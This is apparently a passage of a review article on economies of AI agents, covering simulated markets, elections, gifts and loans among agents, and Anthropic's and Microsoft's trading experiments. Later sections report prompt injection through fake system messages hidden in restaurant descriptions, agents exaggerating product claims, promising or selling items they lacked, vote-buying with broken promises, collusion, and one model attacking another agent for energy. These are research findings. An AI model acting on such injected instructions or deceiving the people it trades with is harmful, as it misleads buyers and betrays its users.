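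Members of the same group later moved the enforcement outside the agents. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) propose designing mechanisms that make obeying the rules worthwhile, instead of engineering agents' preferences. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a ban in its prompt unless somebody attaches a penalty. In their simulated market, a written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, while enforced penalties reduced it substantially.

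Who should hold such powers is an old political question. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, propose borrowing designs from historical states, which differed in who proposed, reviewed and executed decisions and in how they corrected errors. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, starts from the distinction between actor and author in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). An agent that books a room is the actor, and the user who authorised it is the author and is bound by the deal. But when thousands of agents settle on a going price or standard terms, nobody has authorised the result, and every later user has to accept it.

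For this reason Baronchelli, who took part in the naming experiments, thinks that whether a single model behaves well is a question of "the wrong size". Baronchelli would rather have several institutions with different powers than the single sovereign Hobbes wanted to keep order, and judges these institutions by whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach somebody able to put it right.

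### The people behind the scenes

The first two explanations assume that the behaviour is the agents' own. Lee and colleagues say this is not true of pre-programmed trading algorithms, and sceptics say the same of language models, because people also choose their prompts, roles and set-up.

An experimenter can produce a result by writing it into the agents' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, describes a fake-news study in which researchers told agents to show confirmation bias and then reported that the agents' beliefs converged. Language models flagged about half of the prompts in the audit as steering the outcome, though they agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

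Even with a neutral prompt, a model may recognise a famous experiment from its training text. If that text included many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the model may play the game as the textbooks describe. The audit compares this to Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer.

The audit applies this criticism only to claims about human society. If shops do warn their deployed agents against price wars, the warning is a cause of high prices rather than a flaw in the experiment. The settings explanation then becomes the claim that the people who wrote the warnings are responsible for the prices.

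On Moltbook, the social network for agents, people may have intervened more directly. Agents there normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is telling the agent when to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measures this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of the six viral phenomena Li traced on the site began with a clearly autonomous account.

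Irregular posting proves little about any one account, since an unreliable server could also cause it. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, far above their overall share. This shows that the owners of irregular accounts were paying attention, but it doesn't show that they wrote or ordered the posts.

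Prompts also do not always make a difference. When Anthropic gave its game-building agents prescribed roles or a chief executive, the results hardly changed. Yet Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which assigning roles, without instructions on how to act, led agents to coerce or manipulate one another.

### What happens when one part changes

These views imply different predictions about what happens when a researcher replaces the model and keeps the rules, or replaces the rules and keeps the model, although their defenders do not state the predictions in this form.

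| Explanation | New model, same rules and prompts | New rules, same model and prompts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Behaviour changes | Old habits largely persist | Different models behave alike under the same rules |
| The rules | The outcome stays much the same | The outcome changes, whichever model the agents run on | Enforced rules change little, or models still behave very differently under them |
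| The people behind the scenes | The outcome stays the same if both models follow the prompt | The outcome stays the same as long as the prompt points to it | The outcome survives rewording, neutral prompts and the absence of human intervention |

If researchers change only the model, they cannot tell whether the rules or the prompts explain the agents' behaviour, because under either explanation the behaviour should change little. To distinguish the two explanations, they also have to rewrite the prompts.

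It is hard to change the rules without changing the prompts, because agents learn most rules by reading them. Software could change only the incentives by deducting a fine without notice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead compared an unenforced ban, which changes only the text, with enforced rules that were also public. Agents under the enforced rules therefore had new penalties and new information at once. The comparison shows that a ban in the prompt was not enough, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

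The answer may also depend on which conditions the researcher tests. Suppose that without enforcement, agents on model A fix prices in 80% of runs and agents on model B in 20%, while under strict enforcement both do so in 10%. A researcher who compares the models only without enforcement will conclude that the choice of model matters a great deal, while one who compares them only under strict enforcement will conclude that it makes no difference. A researcher has to test both models under both sets of rules to see that the model's effect depends on enforcement.

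The story of the fishing boats suggests another test, which is to replace ten of a hundred cooperative agents with ruthless ones. If dispositions determine how agents behave, the other ninety should go on much as before, but if the rules do, the ninety should become more ruthless wherever that is profitable and stop once it is penalised.

Over longer periods, the effects of the model and the rules become difficult to separate. If ruthless agents earn more, users will choose them and developers will have a reason to train more of them. Hammond and colleagues include such choices among the selection pressures. A short experiment with fixed models cannot detect this process, and a disposition that looks like a property of the model may result from rules that rewarded its predecessors.

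## Does economic exchange arise when nobody scripts it?

Most experiments on trade between AI agents assign some agents to buy and others to sell. An agent told to sell will usually sell, so these experiments show how agents trade but not whether they would start trading on their own. Zhang and Shang gave their agents no economic roles but let them work, vote, talk and give each other energy, which left open whether they would trade.

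### Six agents and three tasks a day

Each world had six identical agents and ran for up to 25 days. Every day it offered three cybersecurity puzzles from a public Google competition, which paid 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. A program checked the answers, and only correct answers brought new energy into the world. Each agent started with 38 units, paid 3 units a day to stay active and paid another 0.08 units whenever it called its language model. An agent with no energy left could not act again. Its balance changed from one day to the next by this rule:

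*E′* = max(0, *E* − 0.08*q* − 3*a* + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*y*ⱼ*w*ⱼ + *R* − *S*)

*E* is the agent's energy on one day and *E′* its energy on the next. The agent made *q* model calls, which used 0.08*q* energy for thinking and talking. It also loses 3*a* energy each day, where *a* is 1 for an active agent and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the day's tasks, and task *j* adds *w*ⱼ energy only if the agent has the right to work on it (*x*ⱼ = 1) and the program accepts its answer (*y*ⱼ = 1). *R* is the energy the agent received from others and *S* the energy it gave them. These gifts move energy between agents without creating any. The maximum keeps the balance from falling below zero.

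Whoever assigns the tasks controls *x*, and through it every agent's income. The agents in each world elected a leader. In six of the 12 main worlds, the leader assigned the tasks. In the other six, the leader had no power and the software assigned the tasks at random. Twelve more worlds repeated the first arrangement with one change each. Half of all the worlds ran on OpenAI's GPT models and half on DeepSeek's models.

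### An economy living on its savings

The 12 main worlds had 72 agents between them. From the totals that Zhang and Shang report, one can work out their energy budget.

| Item | Energy units |
|---|---|
| Starting energy (72 agents × 38) | 2,736 |
| Earned from tasks | 944 |
| **All the energy there ever was** | **3,680** |
| Daily charges (791 days of agent life × 3) | 2,373 |
| Model calls (18,349 × 0.08) | 1,468 |
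| **All charges** | **3,841** |

The charges exceed the supply by 161 units because an agent that owes 3 units but has only 1 loses that 1 and drops out. Nearly three quarters of the energy was there from the start. An active agent spent about 4.9 units a day on about 23 model calls, so without earnings its 38 units would have run out on the eighth day. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

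The scarcity in these worlds came largely from what the agents could or would solve. Keeping six agents active took about 29 units a day, and a single puzzle of the hardest kind paid 34. But the agents submitted only 89 answers across all 12 worlds, and 62 were correct. Those 62 earned 944 units in total, which is possible under the three rates of pay only if 54 or 57 of them were for the easiest puzzles. Models that were better at such puzzles might have had plenty under the same rules.

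Agents that are running out of energy have no surplus to invest or sell, so the experiment mainly shows how agents treat each other while most of them are failing. These failures also affect the measure of inequality, which counts an agent that has dropped out as holding zero. If only one of six agents survives, the Gini coefficient for energy is at its maximum of 0.83, even if the survivor has a single unit left.

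### Gifts, loans and promises

The agents in the main worlds made 86 transfers, totalling 135.35 units. The average transfer was 1.6 units, about half a day's charge, and together they moved less than 4% of the energy. Many were rescues. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy to meet its next daily charge. The transfer covered the shortfall in 32 of those cases, and 30 of the recipients were still active after the charge. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, although the agents there had the same tools.

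Zhang and Shang also found 18 loans in these worlds. They count a loan only if the agents' messages mention a debt and energy flows back within a day, so they leave out loans that were repaid later or never. Loans are closer to exchange than rescues are, because each side gives something. But the agents could offer one another only energy, votes and access to work. They produced no goods for one another, so nothing like a market price could form.

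Elections gave the agents something else to bargain over. Where the leader assigned the tasks, candidates made ten promises to give a particular agent a particular task, and four of those promises led to the promised assignment. Nobody made such a promise where the leader was a figurehead, apparently because the agents understood that a figurehead had no tasks to assign. In one world, an agent asked another for its vote and offered it one of the three tasks and the first choice of category. The candidate won, gave the tasks to other agents and later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

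Giving leaders real control over the work also increased inequality. Zhang and Shang calculated two Gini coefficients each day, one for the number of tasks each agent had received so far and one for the energy it held, and averaged them over the run. This average was 0.085 higher when the leader assigned the tasks. The coefficient rose by 0.15 for energy but only 0.02 for tasks. Leaders with real power gave themselves work more often. Compared with random assignment, their worlds also had about 2.7 fewer days with no tasks assigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

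The evidence for this effect is respectable but limited, because it comes from six worlds of each kind. If the leader's power made no difference, the labels on the worlds would be arbitrary. Of the 400 ways to shuffle those labels within each of the two model families, ten produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This gives a *p*-value of 0.025, exactly the limit that Zhang and Shang had set beforehand. The effect was much larger in the GPT worlds (0.122) than in the DeepSeek worlds (0.047).

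### Why the agents gave

Zhang and Shang attribute the transfers to production. In a separate world without tasks, the agents still had energy balances, daily charges, elections and the ability to give. They sent 83 messages and chose how much energy to draw from a public supply, but never gave each other energy. They had energy to spare, so empty balances cannot explain the lack of giving.

However, a single world is weak evidence, because two of the 12 worlds with production had no transfers either. A simpler explanation is that nobody in the world without tasks needed energy, since its agents all stopped because they reached a separate limit on model calls, not because their energy ran out. Perhaps agents give when somebody is about to fail, whether or not the world contains work.

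Another comparison in the study supports this reading. In four worlds, the agents could still see and transfer their energy, but running out had no effect. Production continued, but transfers almost disappeared. The table compares these worlds with four matching ones in which running out did have an effect.

| Number of events | Energy matters | Energy has no effect | Change in GPT worlds | Change in DeepSeek worlds |
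|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 41 | 1 | −39 | −1 |
| Rescues | 12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Loans | 12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Promises of tasks | 9 | 36 | 0 | +27 |
| Votes exchanged for tasks | 2 | 5 | 0 | +3 |

The last two columns show that the two changes came from different model families. The GPT agents stopped lending and rescuing, while the DeepSeek agents, which had given little in the first place, made many more promises. A reader who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the same agents had switched from lending and rescuing to making promises. With only two worlds per family, though, the difference between families could be chance.

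Some of the extra promises also reflect extra time, since all the agents in the altered worlds survived for 25 days and had more elections to run in. The share of elections with more than one candidate also rose by 42 percentage points, which extra time does not explain. It is odd that agents competed so hard for work whose pay had become worthless. They may have wanted the higher number for its own sake, or they may have treated work as the prize because it was presented as one in their world.

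Changing the wording made less difference. When Zhang and Shang removed the sentence telling agents to survive, rescues continued at about the same rate. When they replaced political terms with neutral symbols, agents still competed for office. They conclude that economic relations depend on the rules a world enforces rather than the language of the prompt.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this conclusion is too broad. In the study, five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and lost energy for all the text they generated, with larger models losing more. In the basic version, agents whose goal was to maximise their own energy never donated. Other agents aimed to maximise the whole group's energy. One of these used 29% of its actions for donations, and almost all the group's donations went to the two largest models, which kept running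 out. Because of the donations, two of the three smaller agents now ran out in some runs too.

One sentence about the goal therefore determined whether agents gave many gifts or none. The two findings are compatible if an instruction to survive adds little to what the rules already imply, while an instruction to help the group specifies whose energy counts. Hansen and colleagues also found that giving depended on need. When they removed the surcharge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, whichever goal they had.

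Scarcity can also lead agents to take resources by force. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, two agents were placed in a world without food, each with 20 units of energy, and could share their energy or kill each other for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83%, while GPT-4.1 did neither. These are old models, and calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

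Worlds with fewer instructions have produced more elaborate arrangements, but the evidence that those arrangements worked is weaker. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents without a set objective could give energy, steal it and leave written notes for others. They drew up a formal energy-sharing protocol and a master plan, but the protocol shows only that they planned to share. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents had budgets and access to the open internet for about twelve weeks, and earned a first income from outside. That is closer to real trade than anything in a closed world, though it is one case.

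### A town where money stops moving

A working economy involves more than giving away a few units of energy. One person's spending becomes another's income, and prices and wages change with demand. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) looked for these features in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, which simulates Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. Unlike Zhang and Shang, they set up the economy's roles in advance. The town had 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. A hundred agents could work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

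The software recorded every rupee. Money could enter only through tourists or the government and leave only through the government, so Regmi and colleagues could follow it from one account to the next. They compared runs in which tourists arrived at different rates.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
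| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items with a new price | 0.27% | 0.32% | no clear change |

With twelve times as many tourists, businesses took in 4.62 times as much revenue, because 50% more of them made sales and each sold about three times as much on average. Wages did not grow, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the businesses kept the extra money.

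The immediate reason is that owners rarely used the controls they had. They used the tool for changing prices about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. Menus came with preset prices that stayed fixed until an owner changed them, and the software did not raise wages when a business became busy. Regmi and colleagues say that prices were sticky partly because of this design, and that they have not separated its effect from that of the agents' passivity. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out. If wages then followed revenue, the problem would be that the agents had not thought of raising them, rather than that they were unable to.

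The agents also had difficulty talking to each other. They kept sending invitations to talk, but 97% failed, mostly because the software limited the number of conversations an agent could be in. This left an employee little chance to ask the owner for a raise.

Human restaurants do not usually reprint their menus or renegotiate pay within two weeks of a busy season starting, so part of the result might look the same in a real town. The agents' response to a gift of money is harder to explain this way. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two weeks later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. Agents in AgentSociety's Texan simulation did consume more when they received a basic income, so hoarding is not a general habit of AI agents.

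The agents' ranking by wealth barely changed in two weeks but changed more in longer runs. Its correlation with the starting ranking was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26. Only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26, but the ranking changed more in every 12-week run than in any two-week run. A two-week experiment can therefore make a slowly changing economy look static.

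The choice of model also mattered. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in place of Qwen, median wealth was 23% lower and 62% more agents moved between fifths of the wealth distribution. But gpt-oss-20b's economic actions failed about twice as often as Qwen's, so some of the difference may be due to difficulty using the software rather than different economic behaviour. Erasing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy in six pairs of runs.

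### Did the agents invent any of this?

Zhang and Shang ask whether economic behaviour can "emerge" under minimal conditions. Their conditions still require that work, scarcity, transfers and voting be possible, but nobody told the agents to lend, to rescue or to trade votes for work. A sceptic can object that this is far from minimal, because the software supplied a currency, a way to transfer it, paid work, elections and an office worth winning. Agents that are able to give energy will sometimes do so.

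That is a fair defence of the smaller claim that the agents chose whom to pay, when, and on what terms, although they did not invent money or elections. Whether this counts as emergence depends on the definition. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming experiments, use the word for coordinated behaviour across a whole population that arises from local interactions without a central institution. A loan between two agents does not meet that definition. A shared custom of rescuing agents that are about to run out would, but transfers were absent from some worlds and differed between the model families.

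Experiments on learning agents show that whether trade emerges can depend heavily on the tools supplied. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents that had never read any text to maximise a reward by trial and error. Some were good at growing apples but preferred bananas, and others the reverse. The agents learned to barter, and when apples became scarcer, their price in bananas generally rose. But they needed a ready-made tool for posting offers such as "one apple for one banana", with software that matched the offers and swapped the fruit. When they had only simple actions for giving fruit away or dropping it, they soon stopped using them.

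The researchers think the reason is that a simple gift is risky. The other agent can eat the apple and give nothing back, so neither learns that giving is worthwhile. In the standard version, agents with the offer tool traded only if hunger also reduced their reward. Without that penalty, each agent ate its fruit at once or grew what it wanted itself, and had nothing left to trade. When the researchers prevented agents from growing the fruit they preferred, trade appeared without the penalty, but it took longer.

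Language-model agents managed what these learners could not. Zhang and Shang's agents could only give energy one way, and nothing enforced repayment, yet some lent energy and got it back. The most likely reason is that their training text described loans. This raises the sceptic's other objection, that a model may be repeating what it learned about markets in training. In the Minecraft villages of *Project Sid* (2024), from the agent developer Altera, 30 agents with the same goal and personality became farmers, miners and guards. In another experiment, after the agents had voted for a lower tax, they paid 9% of their goods instead of 20%. But the report accepts the objection, saying that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how an economy or a democracy would arise from nothing.

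Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models in the naming experiments may have been reproducing an outcome described in their training text. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted that the players would settle on one choice. They think that only a game absent from the models' training text, or control over that text, could rule this out.

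Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that knowing the game does not let a model predict which name will win. The models they tested also believed they were playing against a single opponent. An agent that acted on this belief and stuck to the first name that worked would have kept the whole population from agreeing, because different pairs start with different names. Some populations even abandoned a name that everyone had accepted, which does not happen in the textbook version of the game.

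The reply is weaker for loans and votes, because a great deal of text describes lending to a neighbour in trouble and promising jobs to supporters, whereas no text could have told the agents which arbitrary name to choose. The idea of a loan almost certainly came from training. The timing is harder to attribute to training alone, because agents with the same training made 41 transfers when running out of energy mattered and only one when it did not. Training gave the agents a range of human practices, and the rules influenced which ones they used. Anyone who gives agents a budget and an office to compete for should therefore expect familiar human habits, including vote-buying, even if no prompt mentions them.

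## Who gains when agents trade on people's behalf?

Some economists expect agents that trade for people to make trading much cheaper and to make deals that people would never have bothered to make themselves. Other researchers fear that people with better agents will profit at the expense of everyone else, and that trouble in markets full of agents will spread to the rest of the economy.

### Cheaper trade or an unplanned economy

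The optimistic argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1937 about the costs of using a market. A buyer has to find out what things cost, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do all of this very cheaply. Agents would take over some of the work of brokers and estate agents, but Shahidi and colleagues think the larger effect may come from tasks that people don't attempt today. Few people would spend an evening finding a buyer for a $10 lamp, but an agent might do it for a few cents. The argument assumes that the agent is loyal to its user and that sellers' agents don't collude to keep prices high.

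Making markets easier to use can also cause problems. Applying for a job now takes so little effort that many firms receive several times as many applications as in previous years. Each applicant has a reason to send more, but employers then have more to read and each application is less likely to succeed. Shahidi and colleagues therefore accept that agents could help each user and still make the market as a whole less efficient.

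*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for the markets in which agents deal with one another. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose and emergent if it arises as people adopt agents. It is permeable if events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

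| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A closed market for testing agents safely | A market built for agents in which they trade real goods |
| **Emergent** | Agents deal mostly with each other because trading with people is impractical | Agents simply take part in the existing economy |

Tomašev and colleagues believe the world is heading for the lower right cell, where a sudden crash among agents could do widespread financial harm. They suggest giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money, which would slow the spread of a crisis. They don't propose sealing the agents off completely, because a sealed economy could do nothing useful for people. Even partial separation is difficult because no single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is. Baronchelli finds their warning persuasive and expects a few platforms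 to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe how people could benefit. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday apartment for the same week. The assistant whose user cares less about it could let the other have it in return for payment in the agents' currency, then spend that money on something its user wants more. But such bargaining favours whoever has the better agent. If agents negotiate thousands of times where people would have negotiated once, a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large difference in wealth.

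### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the advantage in a single deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on the company's Slack. The agents wrote listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, and their owners could not intervene once trading began.

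Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of running on Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants did not learn which market it was until the end. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

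The mixed markets allow a fair comparison between the models because each person was assigned a model at random. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
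| Price as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

People in the real market averaged about five deals each, so two more is a considerable advantage. The price differences, which come from comparing sales of the same item, are about an eighth of the average price of $20.05 across the four markets. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder, though the bike's owner benefits either way.

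A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If everyone switched to Opus, the price advantage would disappear. More deals would be an overall gain, since both sides normally expect to benefit from a trade, but it is not clear that better agents increased the number of deals. The four markets closed 782 deals, or about 196 each. The real market closed slightly fewer than that average, even though everyone in it had Opus. Perhaps the Opus agents in the mixed markets took deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

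The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, but with so few people, a real preference could easily go undetected.

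Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might be worse off without realising it. The participants had even seen their results from all four markets, which ordinary customers could not do. A less worrying explanation is that participants noticed the difference but did not mind, since someone who gets the book or bike they wanted may not care much about paying $2.45 too much. The survey does not show which explanation is correct.

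Anthropic also checked whether participants got better prices when they told their agents to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more to begin with. After adjusting for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who did this paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either.

That is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because the participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for tough bargaining may also differ in what they own and what they want. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of selling an item was 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither effect was statistically significant. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted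 their agents affected the results.

The experiment did not test the economists' main claim. Nobody traded without an agent, so it cannot show whether the employees got better deals than they would have made themselves, or how much time they saved. The participants were also volunteers who worked together and were spending money from their employer. One told Claude that it was important to seem nice to coworkers. Strangers with more money at stake might bargain harder, which might widen the gap between good and bad agents.

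### What a five-minute chat leaves out

One participant's agent judged his taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, because it did not know he had it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, examined how much such gaps in knowledge worsen trades. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated with one another so that everyone could take home a book for the summer.

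Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent predicted its person's taste. On average, the agent's ranking put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the person's, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a Kendall's tau of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship between the rankings and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one nearly four times in ten.

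The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they did not know about the people they represented. Bargaining skill could not make up for this missing knowledge. If a reader would most enjoy a crime novel but the agent believes the reader prefers history, even a brilliant negotiator will come back with the best history book available. Also, when one agent bargains badly, another may gain, but nobody benefits when a book goes to someone who will not read it.

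Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may not know what its user wants. The user may be unable to put every preference into words, or the agent may misunderstand what the user did say. Better models should reduce misunderstandings, but they cannot recover preferences the user never expressed. On this view, agents will do best where the goal is simple. A house seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about light, nearby parks and many things they have never thought to mention. Project Swap involves books, which are a matter of taste, so unstated preferences are probably a bigger problem there than in buying printer paper.

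Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence for the earlier finding, because this time the researchers varied the instructions themselves. A better model can therefore negotiate a better deal, but the deal may be for the wrong book. A longer conversation would fix this, but it would use up some of the time that agents are supposed to save. Both experiments also used Anthropic's own employees and Claude agents, so they provide little evidence about markets where rival companies' models trade with each other.

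### Three hundred restaurants and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, simulated a market with invented customers, so the researchers knew exactly what each one wanted. Assistant agents acted for the customers and service agents acted for the businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant could search for businesses by menu, but it had to ask them about prices and amenities before accepting an offer and paying.

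The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained from it:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the business provides every requested item and amenity and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If the items cost $15 on average, *V* is $30. A customer who pays $14 then gains $16 if the restaurant provides everything, but loses $14 if it lacks the live music they asked for. Total customer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

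Conversation between agents made customers better off. Models from the leading companies did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. When the software gave each assistant the three most suitable businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports the transaction-cost argument, because the assistants asked for and got information that might have taken a person several phone calls to collect.

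The assistants were much worse at searching. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search exhaustively where people can only sample, but most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did contact every business it found, but this did not improve its results.

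Bansal and colleagues suspect that haste was part of the problem. The assistants chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least hasty model, took the first offer from a contractor 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Accepting the first adequate offer can make sense when waiting has drawbacks, but these assistants were told to find the lowest price. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by cutting its prices or improving its food.

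### Sellers that write for machines

Businesses could also try to influence the assistants through their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues tested this by writing manipulative descriptions for some of the businesses, rather than having the seller agents devise the tactics. Some descriptions cited invented awards or claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attack was prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in text that it reads as information. For example, a restaurant's description might contain a fake system message telling every agent to choose that restaurant.

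Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though Gemini had some trouble with the strongest prompt injections. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business, and fake awards and reviews also influenced them. How well a customer was protected therefore depended on which model their agent ran on, as prices had in Project Deal.

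All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models use different set-ups, but they suggest that the weaknesses persist. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a product reduced the accuracy of shopping agents by 18.5% to 24.5%, and every model tested was affected.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how two small versions of GPT-5.4 chose between pairs of software tools. Praise in a tool's description raised its share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the agents chose the first tool listed about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude preferred the second tool. Praise also led some agents to choose tools that could not do the job, and a warning in the agents' instructions helped only one of five models.

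Such effects are hard to compare across studies, because one measures accuracy and another the share of choices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes expressing them in money. If an agent is as likely to choose a kettle labelled "bestseller" for $22 as the same kettle without the label for $20, the label is worth $2 to the seller. Agents responded to some marketing cues but not others, in a different pattern from people, and they strongly favoured whichever option came first. Because of such order effects, *PriceBench* (2026) draws conclusions about a model's preferences only if the model is shown not to be simply taking the first option.

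Seller agents may exaggerate even if nobody asks them to. In *Toolflation* (2026), ten data tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products or Instagram accounts. In every round, seller agents rewrote the tools' descriptions, and buyer agents chose a tool from its description alone. The researchers then checked the choices against what the tools had returned. The sellers' claims grew from round to round, although their instructions did not mention rivals or honesty. Some of the five seller models overstated their evidence about ten times as much as others. A vendor could therefore end up with misleading advertisements just by choosing a particular model.

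### When cheating pays

Claims about second-hand goods are harder to check than claims about software, which makes dishonesty more tempting. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market similar to eBay, where 100 agents traded items from a real eBay sample for 30 days. The researchers then put one of five models in control of 20 of the agents and ran the market for another week. They repeated this for every model in three such markets, with ordinary instructions, with deadlines and sales targets, and with instructions to exploit other traders.

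The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Some of these attempts may have been bookkeeping mistakes, since the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Deadlines and targets increased the number of attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break the rules.

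Agents told to exploit others earned their users an average of $33 a week, compared with $20 under ordinary instructions. Most of the increase came from selling items they never had. The effect of these instructions varied greatly between models. With GPT-5.4, the share of sellers' deals that went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than described rose from 14% to 55%. With GPT-5.5, it rose only from 13% to 16%.

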